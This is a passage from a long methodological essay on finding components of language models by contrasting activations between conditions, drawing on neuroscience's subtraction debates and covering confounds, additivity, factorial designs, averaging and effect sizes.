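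The Chinese row shows how activity shared between conditions cancels out in a comparison. Only 27 neurons separate Chinese from all six other languages, and changing them had almost no effect. But one of those six is Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. Another 232 neurons separate Chinese and Japanese together from the other five, and changing those raised the loss on Chinese by 1.24. Without Japanese in the comparison, many of these 232 would presumably have counted as Chinese neurons.

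The above-zero rule also depends on where in the neuron one measures. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate is above zero about 25% of the time, and this share varies between languages. The full activation, the gate times the other quantity, is above zero almost exactly half the time in every layer, so its sign carries little information about the language. When the researchers selected neurons by full activation, LAPE's ratio of damage in the intended language to damage in the others fell from 22.8 to 4.5, and their own method's fell from 273.7 to 193.9.

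### Differences that stay in

Languages can differ in script as well as in vocabulary and grammar. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used LAPE to find the neurons for languages such as Hindi, then wrote the same sentences in Latin letters and ran the method again. The overlap between the two sets (the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either) was typically below 0.3. The sets should have been largely the same if the neurons responded to Hindi as a language. Shuffling the words of each sentence, which destroys the grammar but keeps the script, changed the sets much less, and the overlap was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean.

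Many "Hindi neurons" are probably neurons for Devanagari, the script in which Hindi is normally written. Changing the script also changes the tokens and makes the text less like the model's training data, so an apparent effect of script may partly come from either of these changes. But the separation between Devanagari and romanized Hindi extends beyond the first layers, where different tokens make it inevitable. Verma and colleagues also found it in larger models that handle romanized text better.

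Localizers borrowed from neuroscience raise the same problem. Their designers matched the two conditions for human readers, so the conditions may not be matched for a language model.

**Sentences and non-words.** This contrast has a strong record in brain research, and *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* describes the non-words as perceptually matched to the sentences. But a model receives tokens, and *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) found that non-words tend to split into more tokens than real words, though the reverse also happens. AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every input to 12 tokens, which equalizes the number of tokens but not the number of words. If each non-word takes three tokens, 12 tokens hold only four non-words but might hold an entire sentence of common words. They recorded activations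 at the last token, which would then tend to fall at the end of a sentence in one condition and partway through a string in the other. Units that respond to the end of a sentence could rank highly for that reason alone.

Word frequency is another difference, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the units responded less to scrambled sentences than to intact ones, which contain the same words. Predictability is harder to exclude. A model can predict the next word of a sentence fairly well, the next word of a scrambled or nonsense sentence less well, and the next piece of a non-word string hardly at all. The units' responses follow the same order, so units that track the model's confidence could produce the whole pattern. The weak response to computer code counts against this, because code is often quite predictable. One could test it more directly by repeating a string of non-words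 several times in the input. Models readily continue a repeated sequence, so the string would become predictable without becoming more like language.

**False beliefs and false photographs.** Jamaa and colleagues describe the photograph stories, the control in the theory of mind localizer, as containing no human agents. Units that respond to people, personal names or verbs such as "thinks" would therefore rank highly even if they played no part in working out what someone believes. A better control would keep the people but remove the need to consider their beliefs. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) does this with paired texts about the same game, one about a player's reasons and the other only about the outcome.

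**Hard and easy arithmetic.** Only the hard problems use three-digit numbers, so a unit that responds to such numbers would pass this test without doing any arithmetic. The contrast may not vary difficulty much, because both kinds of problem may be easy for a capable model. The hard problems also have about five times as many possible answers, which adds roughly 2.3 bits of uncertainty about the answer before the calculation (each bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities).

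*An information theory account of cognitive control* (Fan, 2014) makes a similar argument about the brain. In one common experiment, people press a button on most trials and have to hold back on a few. Researchers usually attribute the extra brain activity on the rare trials to inhibition. But if people have to hold back on 20% of trials, each of those trials carries −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits of surprise, compared with 0.32 bits for each of the others. Fan suggests that the brain areas involved may respond to this difference of 2 bits. This is a hypothesis, but both it and the usual explanation fit the original contrast. For arithmetic, a tighter comparison would use problems with and without carrying, such as 178 + 156 and 123 + 145. Both have three-digit numbers, though problems with carrying would still tend to have larger sums unless the researcher matched them.

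### Closer controls, more controls and agreement between contrasts

Minimal pairs, which differ by only a word or two, leave far fewer rival explanations than whole stories do. They also let researchers check where a difference arises. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) proposes such a check for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model prefers the correct sentence of a pair for the right reason, most of the difference in perplexity should come from the words that differ. One could check activations the same way. In a model that reads from left to right, the two sentences produce identical activations until the first changed word, so any difference begins there. But recording only at the last token, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did, mixes the immediate response to the change with everything the model has computed since.

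A closer control also cancels more of the activity that the two conditions share, including activity the task requires. To notice that "these cat" is wrong, a model has to compare the determiner with the noun, and it has to do the same for "these cats". A unit that makes this comparison, and is equally active whatever the result, has a contrast of zero. The contrast picks out only units whose activity depends on the result, including any that respond to errors or surprises in general. Minimal pairs are therefore better evidence about what the selected units respond to than about which units make the comparison.

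Matching conditions can also force researchers to discard data. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) rebuilt pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with very rare words, as in "This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has whopped some galangals". These sentences have about as many words as the versions with common words, but more tokens. The researchers therefore matched the two versions to within one token, which meant discarding many items and left a different subset for each model. They treat the matched comparison as a check, not as a controlled estimate of the effect of frequency. The rare words also made all seven base models better at one kind of agreement, possibly because the common words had made a wrong continuation more likely.

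Using several controls helps if their flaws differ. A unit that responds more to belief stories than to either photograph stories or stories about people without false beliefs is unlikely to be responding merely to people. It also helps to record the average activation in each condition and on a broad sample of ordinary text, not just the differences. If component A averaged 9 on the target inputs, 9 on the control inputs and 1 on ordinary text, these averages would at least show that it was a candidate. Choosing between controls is still difficult. Stoppelman and colleagues could judge backward speech a poor control because they knew from earlier research where to expect a response to speech, but for most tasks nobody knows where in a language model to expect one.

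A stricter remedy is to keep only the components that several contrasts select. Jamaa and colleagues suggest combining the false-belief contrast with one that neuroscientists have used to study empathy, which compares 48 stories about physical or emotional pain with versions that leave the pain out. If the people remain in the painless versions, units that respond only to people should drop out. But units that respond to any difference common to both contrasts would stay, and units that process beliefs but not pain would be lost.

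*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* gives some idea of the drawback, although it combined two scores on the same recordings rather than two contrasts. In Llama-3.1-8B, it separated the neurons selected by both scores from those selected by only one.

| Selected by | Neurons | Added loss, intended language | Ratio to added loss, other languages |
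|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 203 |
| Full range only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 75 |
| LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 5 |

The neurons that both methods selected were the most specific to their language, so requiring agreement improved the list. But it would also discard 1,983 neurons that were still quite specific to the intended language and together had a slightly larger effect on it than the shared neurons did, though about half as much per neuron. The losses would be especially large for English, because LAPE selects only 61 English neurons, so at least 127 of the 188 that the full range identifies would be dropped. Agreement also can't remove a confound that both scores share, and both would favour a neuron for Japanese characters as readily as a neuron for Japanese.

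## Whether the processes in a task simply add up

Suppose a researcher finds a perfect control condition, which requires everything the target task requires except one process and differs from it in no other way. To credit the difference in a component's activation to that process, the researcher still has to reason as follows:

- The target task consists of the control task plus one more process.
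- Adding this process leaves the other processes unchanged (pure insertion).
- A component's activation is the sum of the contributions that all the processes make to it.
- So the difference between the two tasks is the contribution of the added process.

In *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies*, Shulman and Rothman (2019) write out this sum for a brain region. In a simplified version, the region's activity is b₀ + b₁ + b₂ in the control task and b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ in the target task, where b₀ is background activity and the other terms are the contributions of three processes. Subtraction leaves b₃ only if the other terms have the same values in both tasks. If the third process also raises b₁ by 2, the result is b₃ + 2, and the researcher attributes some of the first process's activity to the third. Changes in the background could matter even more.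 Shulman and Rothman estimate that b₀ is about ten times as large as the increments researchers attribute to mental processes, so a 10% change in b₀ would be as large as a typical effect.

### From reaction times to brain scans

The argument is more than a century older than brain imaging. In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders wanted to measure how long mental acts take. The Donders Institute's *Biography F.C. Donders* explains his three tasks with lights and buttons. In the simplest, a person presses a button when a light comes on. In the next, there are two lights and the person responds to only one, so they must also tell the lights apart. In the last, each light has its own button, so they must also choose between responses. If the three tasks took 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds (invented figures), subtracting each time from the next would give 40 milliseconds for telling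 the lights apart and 50 for choosing a response.

But a person who knows which button to press can get a finger ready before the light comes on, and this is harder with two buttons. The last task may therefore slow the movement as well as adding a choice, and the time attributed to choice would include both effects. Donders noticed that people were slower and made more errors when they had to answer a signal on the left with the right hand, or the reverse. So choosing a response does not add the same amount of time to every task.

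According to Sanders's *Reaction processes*, researchers realized only in the late 1960s that nobody had seriously tested Donders's hypothesis. In 1969 Saul Sternberg proposed a different approach, the *additive factors method*, in which the researcher keeps the same task but varies several of its features. If two features affect separate stages, their effects on the total time should add up. The experiment can therefore confirm or refute additivity, which Donders had to assume.

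Brain researchers nevertheless began with Donders's version. In the late 1980s they started to add a process to a task, subtract one scan from another and assign the remaining activity to the added process. Karl Friston and Cathy Price, who worked in this field from its early years, call this inference "our first misconception" in *Modules and brain mapping* (2011).

### Object naming

The best-known objection is *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), in which Friston, Price and four colleagues argued that pure insertion does not hold for the way the brain carries out mental processes. They supported this with an experiment on naming objects, which involves recognizing an object and retrieving the sound of its name (*phonological retrieval*). They varied these two processes separately to measure the effect of each with and without the other.

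The inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, responded to object recognition, and this response was much stronger when people also had to retrieve the object's name. Yet retrieving a name did not activate the region by itself. Invented numbers show the pattern:

| | No name retrieval | Name retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **No object recognition** | 50 | 50 |
| **Object recognition** | 54 | 60 |

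A researcher who added name retrieval to a task without objects would find a difference of 0 and conclude that the region plays no part in retrieving names. If the task included objects, the difference would be 6, which would suggest that the region does play a part.

Friston, Price and colleagues concluded that the region helps retrieve names when people name objects. This is plausible, but the result doesn't prove it. People may look more carefully at an object when they have to name it than when they only have to recognize it, and this could raise activity in a region that deals only with recognition. The experiment does show that the region's response to objects depends on whether people are also naming them, so no single number can describe the contribution of name retrieval.

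*Imaging neuroscience* (Friston, 1998) describes a case in which even the direction of an effect depended on the task. People produced words at various rates, either by repeating a letter they heard or by coming up with a word that began with it. In part of the temporal cortex, activity rose with the rate when people repeated the letter and fell with the rate when they came up with words. An experiment with only one of these conditions would have given a clear but misleading answer about how the region responds to producing words.

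### The two-by-two design

These experiments use a factorial design, the kind that Friston and colleagues recommended over separate localizers in the 2006 debate. The smallest version has two factors, x and y, each absent (0) or present (1), which gives four conditions. Let m₁₀ be a component's average activation when x is present and y is absent, and define m₀₀, m₀₁ and m₁₁ in the same way. The *interaction* is

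(m₁₁ − m₀₁) − (m₁₀ − m₀₀)

The first bracket is the effect of adding x when y is present, and the second is its effect when y is absent. If the factors simply add up, the brackets are equal and the interaction is zero. In the table on object naming, the interaction is (60 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 6.

Even a very simple unit can have an interaction. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, x + y − 1), which means that it adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero:

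| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x = 0** | 0 | 0 |
| **x = 1** | 0 | 1 |

The unit responds only when x and y occur together. An experimenter who leaves y out of both conditions and adds x to one of them sees no change. Another, who includes y in both conditions and adds x to one, sees the output rise from 0 to 1. Both measured the unit correctly, but they would reach opposite conclusions about whether it responds to x.

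The contributions of x and y also don't add up to the output. When both factors are present, the output is 1 and removing either one lowers it by 1, so their contributions seem to total 2. If the experimenters instead start with neither factor and add each one alone, both contributions are 0, which leaves the output of 1 unexplained. This happens even though x and y don't change each other. Pure insertion can therefore hold for the processes while additivity fails for the component that a researcher records.

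Friston, Price and colleagues propose measuring the effect of a process by its *main effect*, the average of its effects with and without the other factor. For this unit the main effect of x is 0.5, which is wrong in both contexts, so it is safer to report the averages for all four conditions. Testing for the interaction takes more data. If all four conditions have the same scatter s and the same number of inputs n, the standard error of the interaction is √(4s²/n), compared with √(2s²/n) for an ordinary contrast, so equal precision requires twice as many inputs per condition. Doubling the inputs is a real burden with a brain scanner but a minor one with a language model.

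An interaction can also come from the way researchers process the activations. Suppose a unit's activation is −1 with neither factor and each factor adds 1, which gives −1, 0, 0 and 1 across the four conditions. These values are additive, but their absolute values are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which have an interaction of 2. A study that takes absolute activations before computing its contrast, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did, could find an interaction that is absent from the raw activations.

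### Why transformers break the premise

In transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, the residual stream is a sum over layers. That does not make it a sum over the processes in a task, which the subtraction argument requires. What a layer adds depends on everything already in the stream, and at least three common operations make this dependence non-additive.

**Gated neurons** multiply a gate value by another quantity. Suppose factor x raises the gate value from 1 to 3 and factor y raises the other quantity from 1 to 2. The activation is 1 with neither factor, 3 with x alone, 2 with y alone and 6 with both. Adding x therefore raises the activation by 2 without y and by 4 with y.

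**Normalization** rescales the whole vector before it enters a layer, usually by dividing every coordinate by a measure of the vector's size. For example, if normalization divides a two-coordinate vector by its length, (3, 0) becomes (1, 0). If a new process adds 4 to the second coordinate, the vector becomes (3, 4), which has length 5, and the layer receives (0.6, 0.8). The first coordinate of the layer's input falls from 1 to 0.6 even though the process changed only the second.

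**Attention** moves information between tokens. Each token receives a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it, and the weights sum to one. If there are two tokens with equal scores, each gets a weight of 1/2. Adding a third token with the same score reduces each weight to 1/3. A longer or more complicated target input can therefore weaken the influence of words it shares with the control input.

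Training can also create interactions that the task doesn't require. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled how much of the signal came from a word, from its grammatical class, and from the particular combination of the two. In some of the languages, the combination contributed nothing. Networks whose neurons replaced negative values with zero still developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Linear networks can't develop such an interaction. The interaction was small, though, with a median share of about 0.6% of the representation in the widest networks. So a nonlinear network can be nearly additive, but researchers have to measure how far a real model departs from additivity.

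### Factorial designs in language models

Such measurements are still rare in language models. In brain imaging, a PubMed search by Friston and Price found that by 2011 more papers mentioned "interaction" (1,854) than "subtraction" (1,615). Studies that select components of language models by comparing activations between conditions have mostly used only two conditions. Factorial analysis is easier to find in research on the models' behaviour. For example, *Mind the instructions* (2023) tests for interactions between two or three features of a prompt, but it measures the accuracy of the model's answers rather than its activations.

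Houghton and colleagues did apply a factorial analysis to activations in six pretrained models. They chose 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. After averaging each word's activations over its contexts, they divided the result into a part specific to the word, a part specific to the category, and the interaction. These are the ranges over the six models:

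| Share of the averaged representation | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Category | 4–8% | 5–10% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

For nouns and verbs, the interaction was larger than the effect of the category. The difference between "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb is therefore mostly specific to "walk". This word-specific part cancels out only in an average over many words. If the interaction's share is three times the category's, a contrast based on three randomly chosen words will contain about as much word-specific difference as general difference between nouns and verbs. The interaction was below 1% at the input to the first layer and grew with depth, as one would expect if the model's own processing creates it.

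Whether an argument is valid can depend entirely on the interaction between two factors. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, built 10,720 short arguments from rules of the form "if A, then B". The second premise affirms or denies either A or B. The argument is valid if the premise affirms A or denies B, and invalid if it denies A or affirms B. A unit that outputs 1 for valid arguments and 0 for invalid ones would average 0.5 for both affirmations and denials, and 0.5 for premises about either A or B. Both main effects would therefore be zero, and the unit's response to the argument's form would be entirely interaction.

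Kean and Boix-Adsera used their design to find a small part of the activations that preserves logical performance, and did not test individual units for interactions. But one of their results implies that the models have such interactions. Their linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of activations, distinguished valid from invalid arguments almost perfectly by layer 21 of Qwen3-8B and layer 24 of Gemma-4-12B. If each activation were just the sum of a contribution for "denies" and a contribution for "concerns B", every weighted sum of activations would be additive too, and none could separate the valid pair of combinations from the invalid pair.

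Some existing experiments need only a new analysis to test whether processes add up. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested their language units on sentences, word lists, nonsense sentences and lists of non-words, which cover every combination of real or meaningless words with or without grammatical structure. One could compute for each unit whether structure has the same effect with meaningless words as with real ones.

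The theory of mind localizer compares stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. It would need two more conditions, stories about true beliefs and stories about accurate photographs, to form a two-by-two design. A unit that responds equally to people in every story would then have an interaction of zero, but so would a unit that computes what a character believes and responds equally whether the belief is true or false. Even with this design, the researcher would have to look at all four averages.

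### How much additivity a contrast needs

Defenders of subtraction can cite cases where additivity held when tested. *Timing the Brain* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a number was above or below five. Stanislas Dehaene divided this task into four stages, each of which should be affected by a different factor. Whether the number was written as a digit or a word should affect reading, its distance from five should affect the comparison, the hand used should affect the response, and whether the answer was correct should affect the final check for errors. The effects of the four factors on reaction time added up. This is good evidence for separate stages but weaker evidence that activations add up, because the durations of successive stages sum to the total time, whereas a component's activation may depend on several processes at once.

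*Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* combines observations of healthy people with those of a patient, JB, whose short-term memory was selectively impaired. It concludes that subtraction works at least for holding speech sounds in memory, and leaves open whether it also works for processes such as understanding meaning. Testing one kind of process at a time seems like the right way to settle the matter.

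Approximate additivity may also be enough, and there is a mathematical reason to expect it when two conditions are very similar. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied *activation patching*, in which researchers replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. The component and the rest of the model can each be in the state produced by either input, which gives four combinations and the same interaction formula. Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved that, for a smooth function, the interaction is at most

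(change in the component) × (change in the rest) × (maximum curvature)

Curvature measures how far the later computation departs from a straight line. Halving both changes reduces the upper limit to a quarter of its previous value or less. The same limit applies if the output is a later unit's activation instead of the model's answer.

Their experiments fit this. One task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name. The researchers ranked GPT-2's attention heads by their effect when the rest of the model was processing the original sentence, and again when it was processing an altered one. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the altered sentence only swapped the names, but 0.51 when it used different names and repeated none of them. In the latter comparison, one head improved the score by 2.58 when the rest of the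 model was processing the altered sentence, but by only 0.29 when it was processing the original.

This is an argument for closely matched conditions, but their main drawback remains. Although swapping the names gave a nearly additive contrast, both sentences still repeat a name, and the ranking left out four heads that help detect the repetition.

How good an approximation has to be depends on its use. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) fitted an additive model to the representations of text encoders, in which each attribute of a text, such as "negative" or "Mexican", makes a fixed contribution. Even for the largest encoder, the additive model left more than half of the variance unexplained. But adding an interaction term did not improve a model that predicts representations from attributes, so the researchers kept that model additive.

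A *conjunction* keeps only components that respond more to the target than to each of several controls. It is a partial safeguard that requires less than a full factorial design. *On Emergent Social World Models* applies this brain-imaging method to language models, scoring each unit by its lowest t across all pairs of target and control sets. For two of its story collections, the units selected this way overlapped by 50% and 66% with those selected by pooling the stories and computing one t. The effects of ablating the two sets of units were not credibly different, and the conjunction's units were less reliable on new stories. A high lowest t shows that a difference isn't peculiar to one control, but the size of the difference may still vary between controls, so interactions can remain.

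Some critics argue that subtraction is circular even with these repairs, because researchers assume that the mind consists of separate processes and then interpret every difference as one of them. A single subtraction is indeed poor evidence for the processes researchers assume, but further experiments can test the assumption. Researchers may get conflicting results from two controls, or find a large interaction in a factorial experiment, as in object naming. Either result gives them reason to change their list of processes.

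Many uses of contrasts don't require pure insertion. The finding that a component responds differently in two conditions holds whatever the reason for the difference, and a localizer only has to find components for further tests. Additivity is necessary when researchers attribute the whole difference to one process or expect the same difference in a new context. Both experimenters who studied the unit max(0, x + y − 1) would have been right if they had reported only whether adding x raised its output at the value of y they used.

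## What averaging over inputs hides and what it inflates

Even the claim that a component responds differently between conditions rests on a difference between averages, and averaging has a different effect on network activations than on brain recordings. If a person in a scanner sees the same picture twice, the two recordings differ because of noise in the machine, changes in blood flow and shifts in attention. Averaging over repetitions reduces this variation, and if the noise is independent from trial to trial, the average of 100 trials is a tenth as noisy as a single trial.

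A language model that receives the same input twice produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. A chatbot can still give two answers to one question because the program usually picks each token partly at random after the model has computed its activations. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen ran Qwen3-32B at 16-bit and 8-bit precision and found that its neurons were tuned to numbers equally strongly in both.

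Running a model on one sentence 500 times is therefore no better than running it once. Researchers instead average over different inputs, which hides real differences in how the component responds to them.

### Which inputs an average describes

Jamaa and colleagues drew their 100 easy problems at random from additions and subtractions with numbers between 1 and 20. There are only 800 such problems (20 × 20 × 2), so a model could process them all quickly, and the average would have no sampling error. A standard error matters only for drawing conclusions about inputs researchers haven't run, and it assumes that the inputs they did run are a random sample of those they care about.

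Researchers usually care about something much larger than the inputs they tested, such as arithmetic or English. In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark criticized his field for testing a sample of words and treating it as if it were the whole language. The usual statistics allowed for differences between people but not between words, so a result could depend on an unlucky choice of words and still look reliable. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that in extreme cases false positives were at least ten times as common as they should have been.

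Brain imaging has the same problem. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reanalysed scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and 3 geometric shapes. The standard analysis, which treats only the people as a sample, gave a z value of 26 for the difference between faces and shapes in the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. Like t, z is a difference divided by its uncertainty. Treating the pictures as a sample too reduced it to 2.8. Of 100 brain regions, 59 had a z above 3 in the standard analysis and only 2 did in the new one.

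The estimated responses of the amygdala hardly changed, but the uncertainty about them grew. The fusiform face area had the largest z in the standard analysis (31), but its difference was no longer significant in the new analysis because its response varied so much from face to face. Using more inputs largely solves the problem. In another dataset, the mental arithmetic problems came from a pool of over 7,000, and the new analysis lowered the average z by only 4%. For a listening task that used the same six stories for nearly everyone, the drop was 45%.

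The localizer studies of language models avoid Clark's mistake within each model because they compute t values from the variation between inputs. But researchers can still make the mistake when they compare models. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave all their models the same ten false-belief stories, so a quirk of those stories would affect every model, and researchers could not detect it by checking whether the models agree. Ten stories are enough to find the theory of mind network reliably in a person's brain, but in the models, the theory-of-mind units were more scattered across the layers than the units from the other two localizers. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the small number of stories may be the reason.

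A large number of inputs can also carry little information if the inputs resemble each other. Suppose a researcher counts every token of every story as a separate input. With N tokens in total, m tokens per story and a correlation of ρ between tokens from the same story, the number of independent inputs that would give an equally precise average is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If tokens in the same story have a correlation of 0.2, ten stories of 100 tokens each are worth about 48 independent tokens, not 1,000. Longer stories would hardly help, because ten stories with that correlation can never be worth more than 50 independent tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues and Jamaa and colleagues avoid this problem by reducing each story to one number per unit before computing t. Sentences from a template raise a similar problem, because a thousand of them vary less than a thousand sentences from different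 books. Adding more inputs of one kind also doesn't show how a unit responds to other kinds. Jamaa and colleagues recommend adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks to the arithmetic contrast.

### What an average hides

Component C in the invented network had a contrast of zero because its target activations of 4 and 0 averaged to its control value of 2. Suppose the task is to say whether a sum is even, and C outputs 4 for even sums and 0 for odd ones. C carries the answer, but averaging hides this. Histograms of C's target and control values would not overlap, so a method that compares the full distributions would find C. Splitting the target inputs by their answers would also work, since C's contrast between even and odd sums is 4.

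**Rare responses.** Some units respond strongly to a few inputs and not at all to the rest. Suppose a unit outputs a on k of the n target inputs and 0 on all other inputs, including the controls. Its average in the target condition is ak/n, and its t works out as approximately

t = √(k / (1 − k/n))

The strength of the response, a, cancels out, so a unit that responds to 2 of 100 target inputs has a t of about 1.4 whether it outputs 10 or 1,000 on them. If it outputs 10, its contrast is 0.2. Another unit with the same contrast but a standard deviation of 0.2 in both conditions would have a t of 7.1. The neuron that adds "John" in texts about the password cracker John the Ripper would have to respond to about 25 texts in a large collection to reach a t of 5, if it output 0 on all the others. A simple way to find units that respond strongly but rarely is to look at the inputs that activate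 each unit most.

**Responses to middle values.** Wu, Zhao and Chen gave 17 models prompts such as "The number is 17", with every number from 1 to 40, and recorded neuron activations at the number. They ranked the neurons by linear correlation, which measures how closely activation follows a straight line as the number grows. The top neurons were all *monotonic*, meaning that their activation steadily rises or steadily falls. This could suggest that all of the models' number neurons are monotonic.

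They then ranked the neurons by how well a quadratic curve, a + bn + cn², predicted their activations on numbers held out from the fit. Unlike a straight line, this curve can rise and then fall. They counted a neuron as bell-shaped if the curve peaked somewhere from 5 to 36 and explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variance than a straight line did. All 17 models had bell-shaped number neurons, with hundreds to thousands in each. Among each model's 30 best-fitting neurons, the bell-shaped share ranged from zero in six models to 43% in Llama-3.1-70B. These percentages depend on the 15-point threshold, but the list from linear correlation would contain no bell-shaped neurons at any such threshold.

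Some of these neurons seem to respond to the size of the number rather than to particular digits. One in Llama-3.1-8B peaked near 18, and its curves for digits and for spelled-out numbers nearly coincided. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation between the two curves was 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The evidence was weaker in most of the Qwen models.

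A linear fit can miss a neuron that responds most to a particular number. Over the numbers 1 to 40, if a neuron's activation peaks at 20.5 and falls off equally on both sides, its linear correlation with the number is zero, and so is its contrast between 21 to 40 and 1 to 20. The arithmetic localizer compares numbers up to 20 with numbers from 100 to 200, so a neuron that responds most to numbers around 60 could easily have a contrast near zero.

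Suppose a model places each number on a line, reads its position with constant noise, and must distinguish numbers in proportion to how often they occur. Wu, Zhao and Chen show that the best position for n is then the share of all occurrences that are n or smaller. This share always rises with n, and roughly like the logarithm of n if the frequency of n is proportional to 1/n. A researcher who had used only linear correlation could have taken the monotonic neurons on the list as confirmation of this theory. But the theory concerns a single position that the whole model represents, and individual neurons can contribute to it without being monotonic.

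Wu, Zhao and Chen's second criterion is only partly neutral about shape, although they describe it as neutral. A quadratic curve would fit badly if a neuron responded to every even number, or only to 18. Plotting the average activation for each of the 40 numbers would reveal either pattern.

### Averaging over tokens

Researchers also average within each input. The arithmetic and theory of mind localizers averaged a unit's activations over all tokens, while AlKhamissi and colleagues' language localizer and Kryvosheieva and colleagues' agreement localizer used only the activation at the last token.

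Averaging over tokens dilutes brief responses. If a unit outputs 10 at the one token that reveals a false belief and 0 everywhere else, its average is 0.1 in a story of 100 tokens and 0.2 in a story of 50. Stories of different lengths could therefore produce a contrast even if the response were identical. The average also includes tokens that come before the model has enough information to do the task. In "178 + 156", a model that reads from left to right can't start adding until it reaches the second number, so earlier activations can't reflect the addition.

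Reading only the last token avoids the dilution but misses units that are active only earlier. A unit might detect the false belief in the middle of a story and be inactive at the end, even though the processing of later tokens depends on its output. AlKhamissi and colleagues' theory of mind prompts also end with an answer, so activations at the last token might mainly reflect which answer it was. Wu, Zhao and Chen instead took the highest activation on any token in one of their searches for language-specific neurons. This preserves brief responses wherever they occur, but a longer text has more chances to produce a high value.

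Removing the units found by the two localizers that used only the last token did clearly more damage on average than removing random units. The localizers that averaged over tokens gave much weaker results. Averaging may be part of the reason, but the tasks also differed, and the successful localizers used at least 240 inputs per condition, while the others used 10 or 100. Researchers could separate these explanations by running each localizer on the same inputs with the last token and then with the average over tokens.

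### Significance and effect size

Averaging over many inputs can make a tiny difference look impressive. The *effect size* d expresses a contrast in units of the spread across inputs:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, or the square root of the average of s₁² and s₂² if the two conditions differ. With n inputs in each condition, Welch's t becomes

t = d × √(n/2)

The t statistic grows with the number of inputs, but the effect size doesn't. The second column of this table gives the chance that a random target input produces a higher activation than a random control input, assuming activations in each condition are normally distributed.

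| Effect size d | Chance that target is higher | t at n = 10 | t at n = 100 | t at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 1.1 | 3.5 | 35.4 |
| 1 | 76% | 2.2 | 7.1 | 70.7 |
| 2.5 | 96% | 5.6 | 17.7 | 176.8 |

A t of 7.1 can come from an effect size of 1 with 100 inputs or from an effect size of 0.1 with 10,000. Both are highly significant, even after correcting for the number of units compared, but in the second case the two conditions are almost indistinguishable on any single input. Copying each of 100 inputs 100 times would multiply t by ten without adding information, so n should count only independent inputs.

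AlKhamissi and colleagues' index of how selective each layer is for language has this problem. For each unit, they compute p, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. They then add up 1 − p over the units in a layer with p below 0.05 after correcting for multiple tests, and divide by the number of units in the layer. With ten times as many sentences, more units would pass the threshold and the index would rise, even for the same model. The index is reasonable for comparing layers that received the same sentences, but it doesn't measure what share of a layer is devoted to language. They do report effect sizes for their ablation experiments, in which removing the top 0.125% of language units had an effect of 0.8 on performance, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units.

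Researchers who keep the top 1% of units avoid part of the problem. If both conditions have n inputs, every unit's t is its effect size d times the same number, so ranking units by t or by d gives the same list. Adding inputs makes the ranking more accurate but doesn't favour units with small effects.

Component E had a contrast of only 0.5, but its effect size is 2.5, compared with 1.5 for B, because its activation varies so little from input to input. That variation depends partly on which inputs are used. If E had a standard deviation of 1 on a more varied set with the same averages, its effect size would be only 0.5. Inputs from a narrow template can therefore increase effect sizes as well as t.

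A large effect size does not mean a large effect on the network. If E is a neuron, its extra activation of 0.5 adds half of its fixed vector to the residual stream, no matter how consistent that increase is. The plain contrast is closer to what the rest of the network receives, although the length of the vector also matters. Researchers should report the contrast, the standard deviation and the number of inputs, because none of them can replace the others.

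### Responses over most of the brain

Gonzalez-Castillo, Saad and colleagues (2012), in *BOLD Connectivity Dynamics*, tested how a map of brain activity changes when the number of trials becomes very large. Participants decided whether characters on a screen were letters or numbers, a simple visual task that also required attention. A typical study might scan 20 people for a few dozen trials each. The neuroscience blogger Neuroskeptic explains in *Does Brain Scanning Show Just the Tip of the Iceberg?* that this one scanned only three people, but each did the task 500 times. If the noise is independent between trials, averaging over 500 of them reduces it about 22-fold, compared with about 6-fold for 36 trials.

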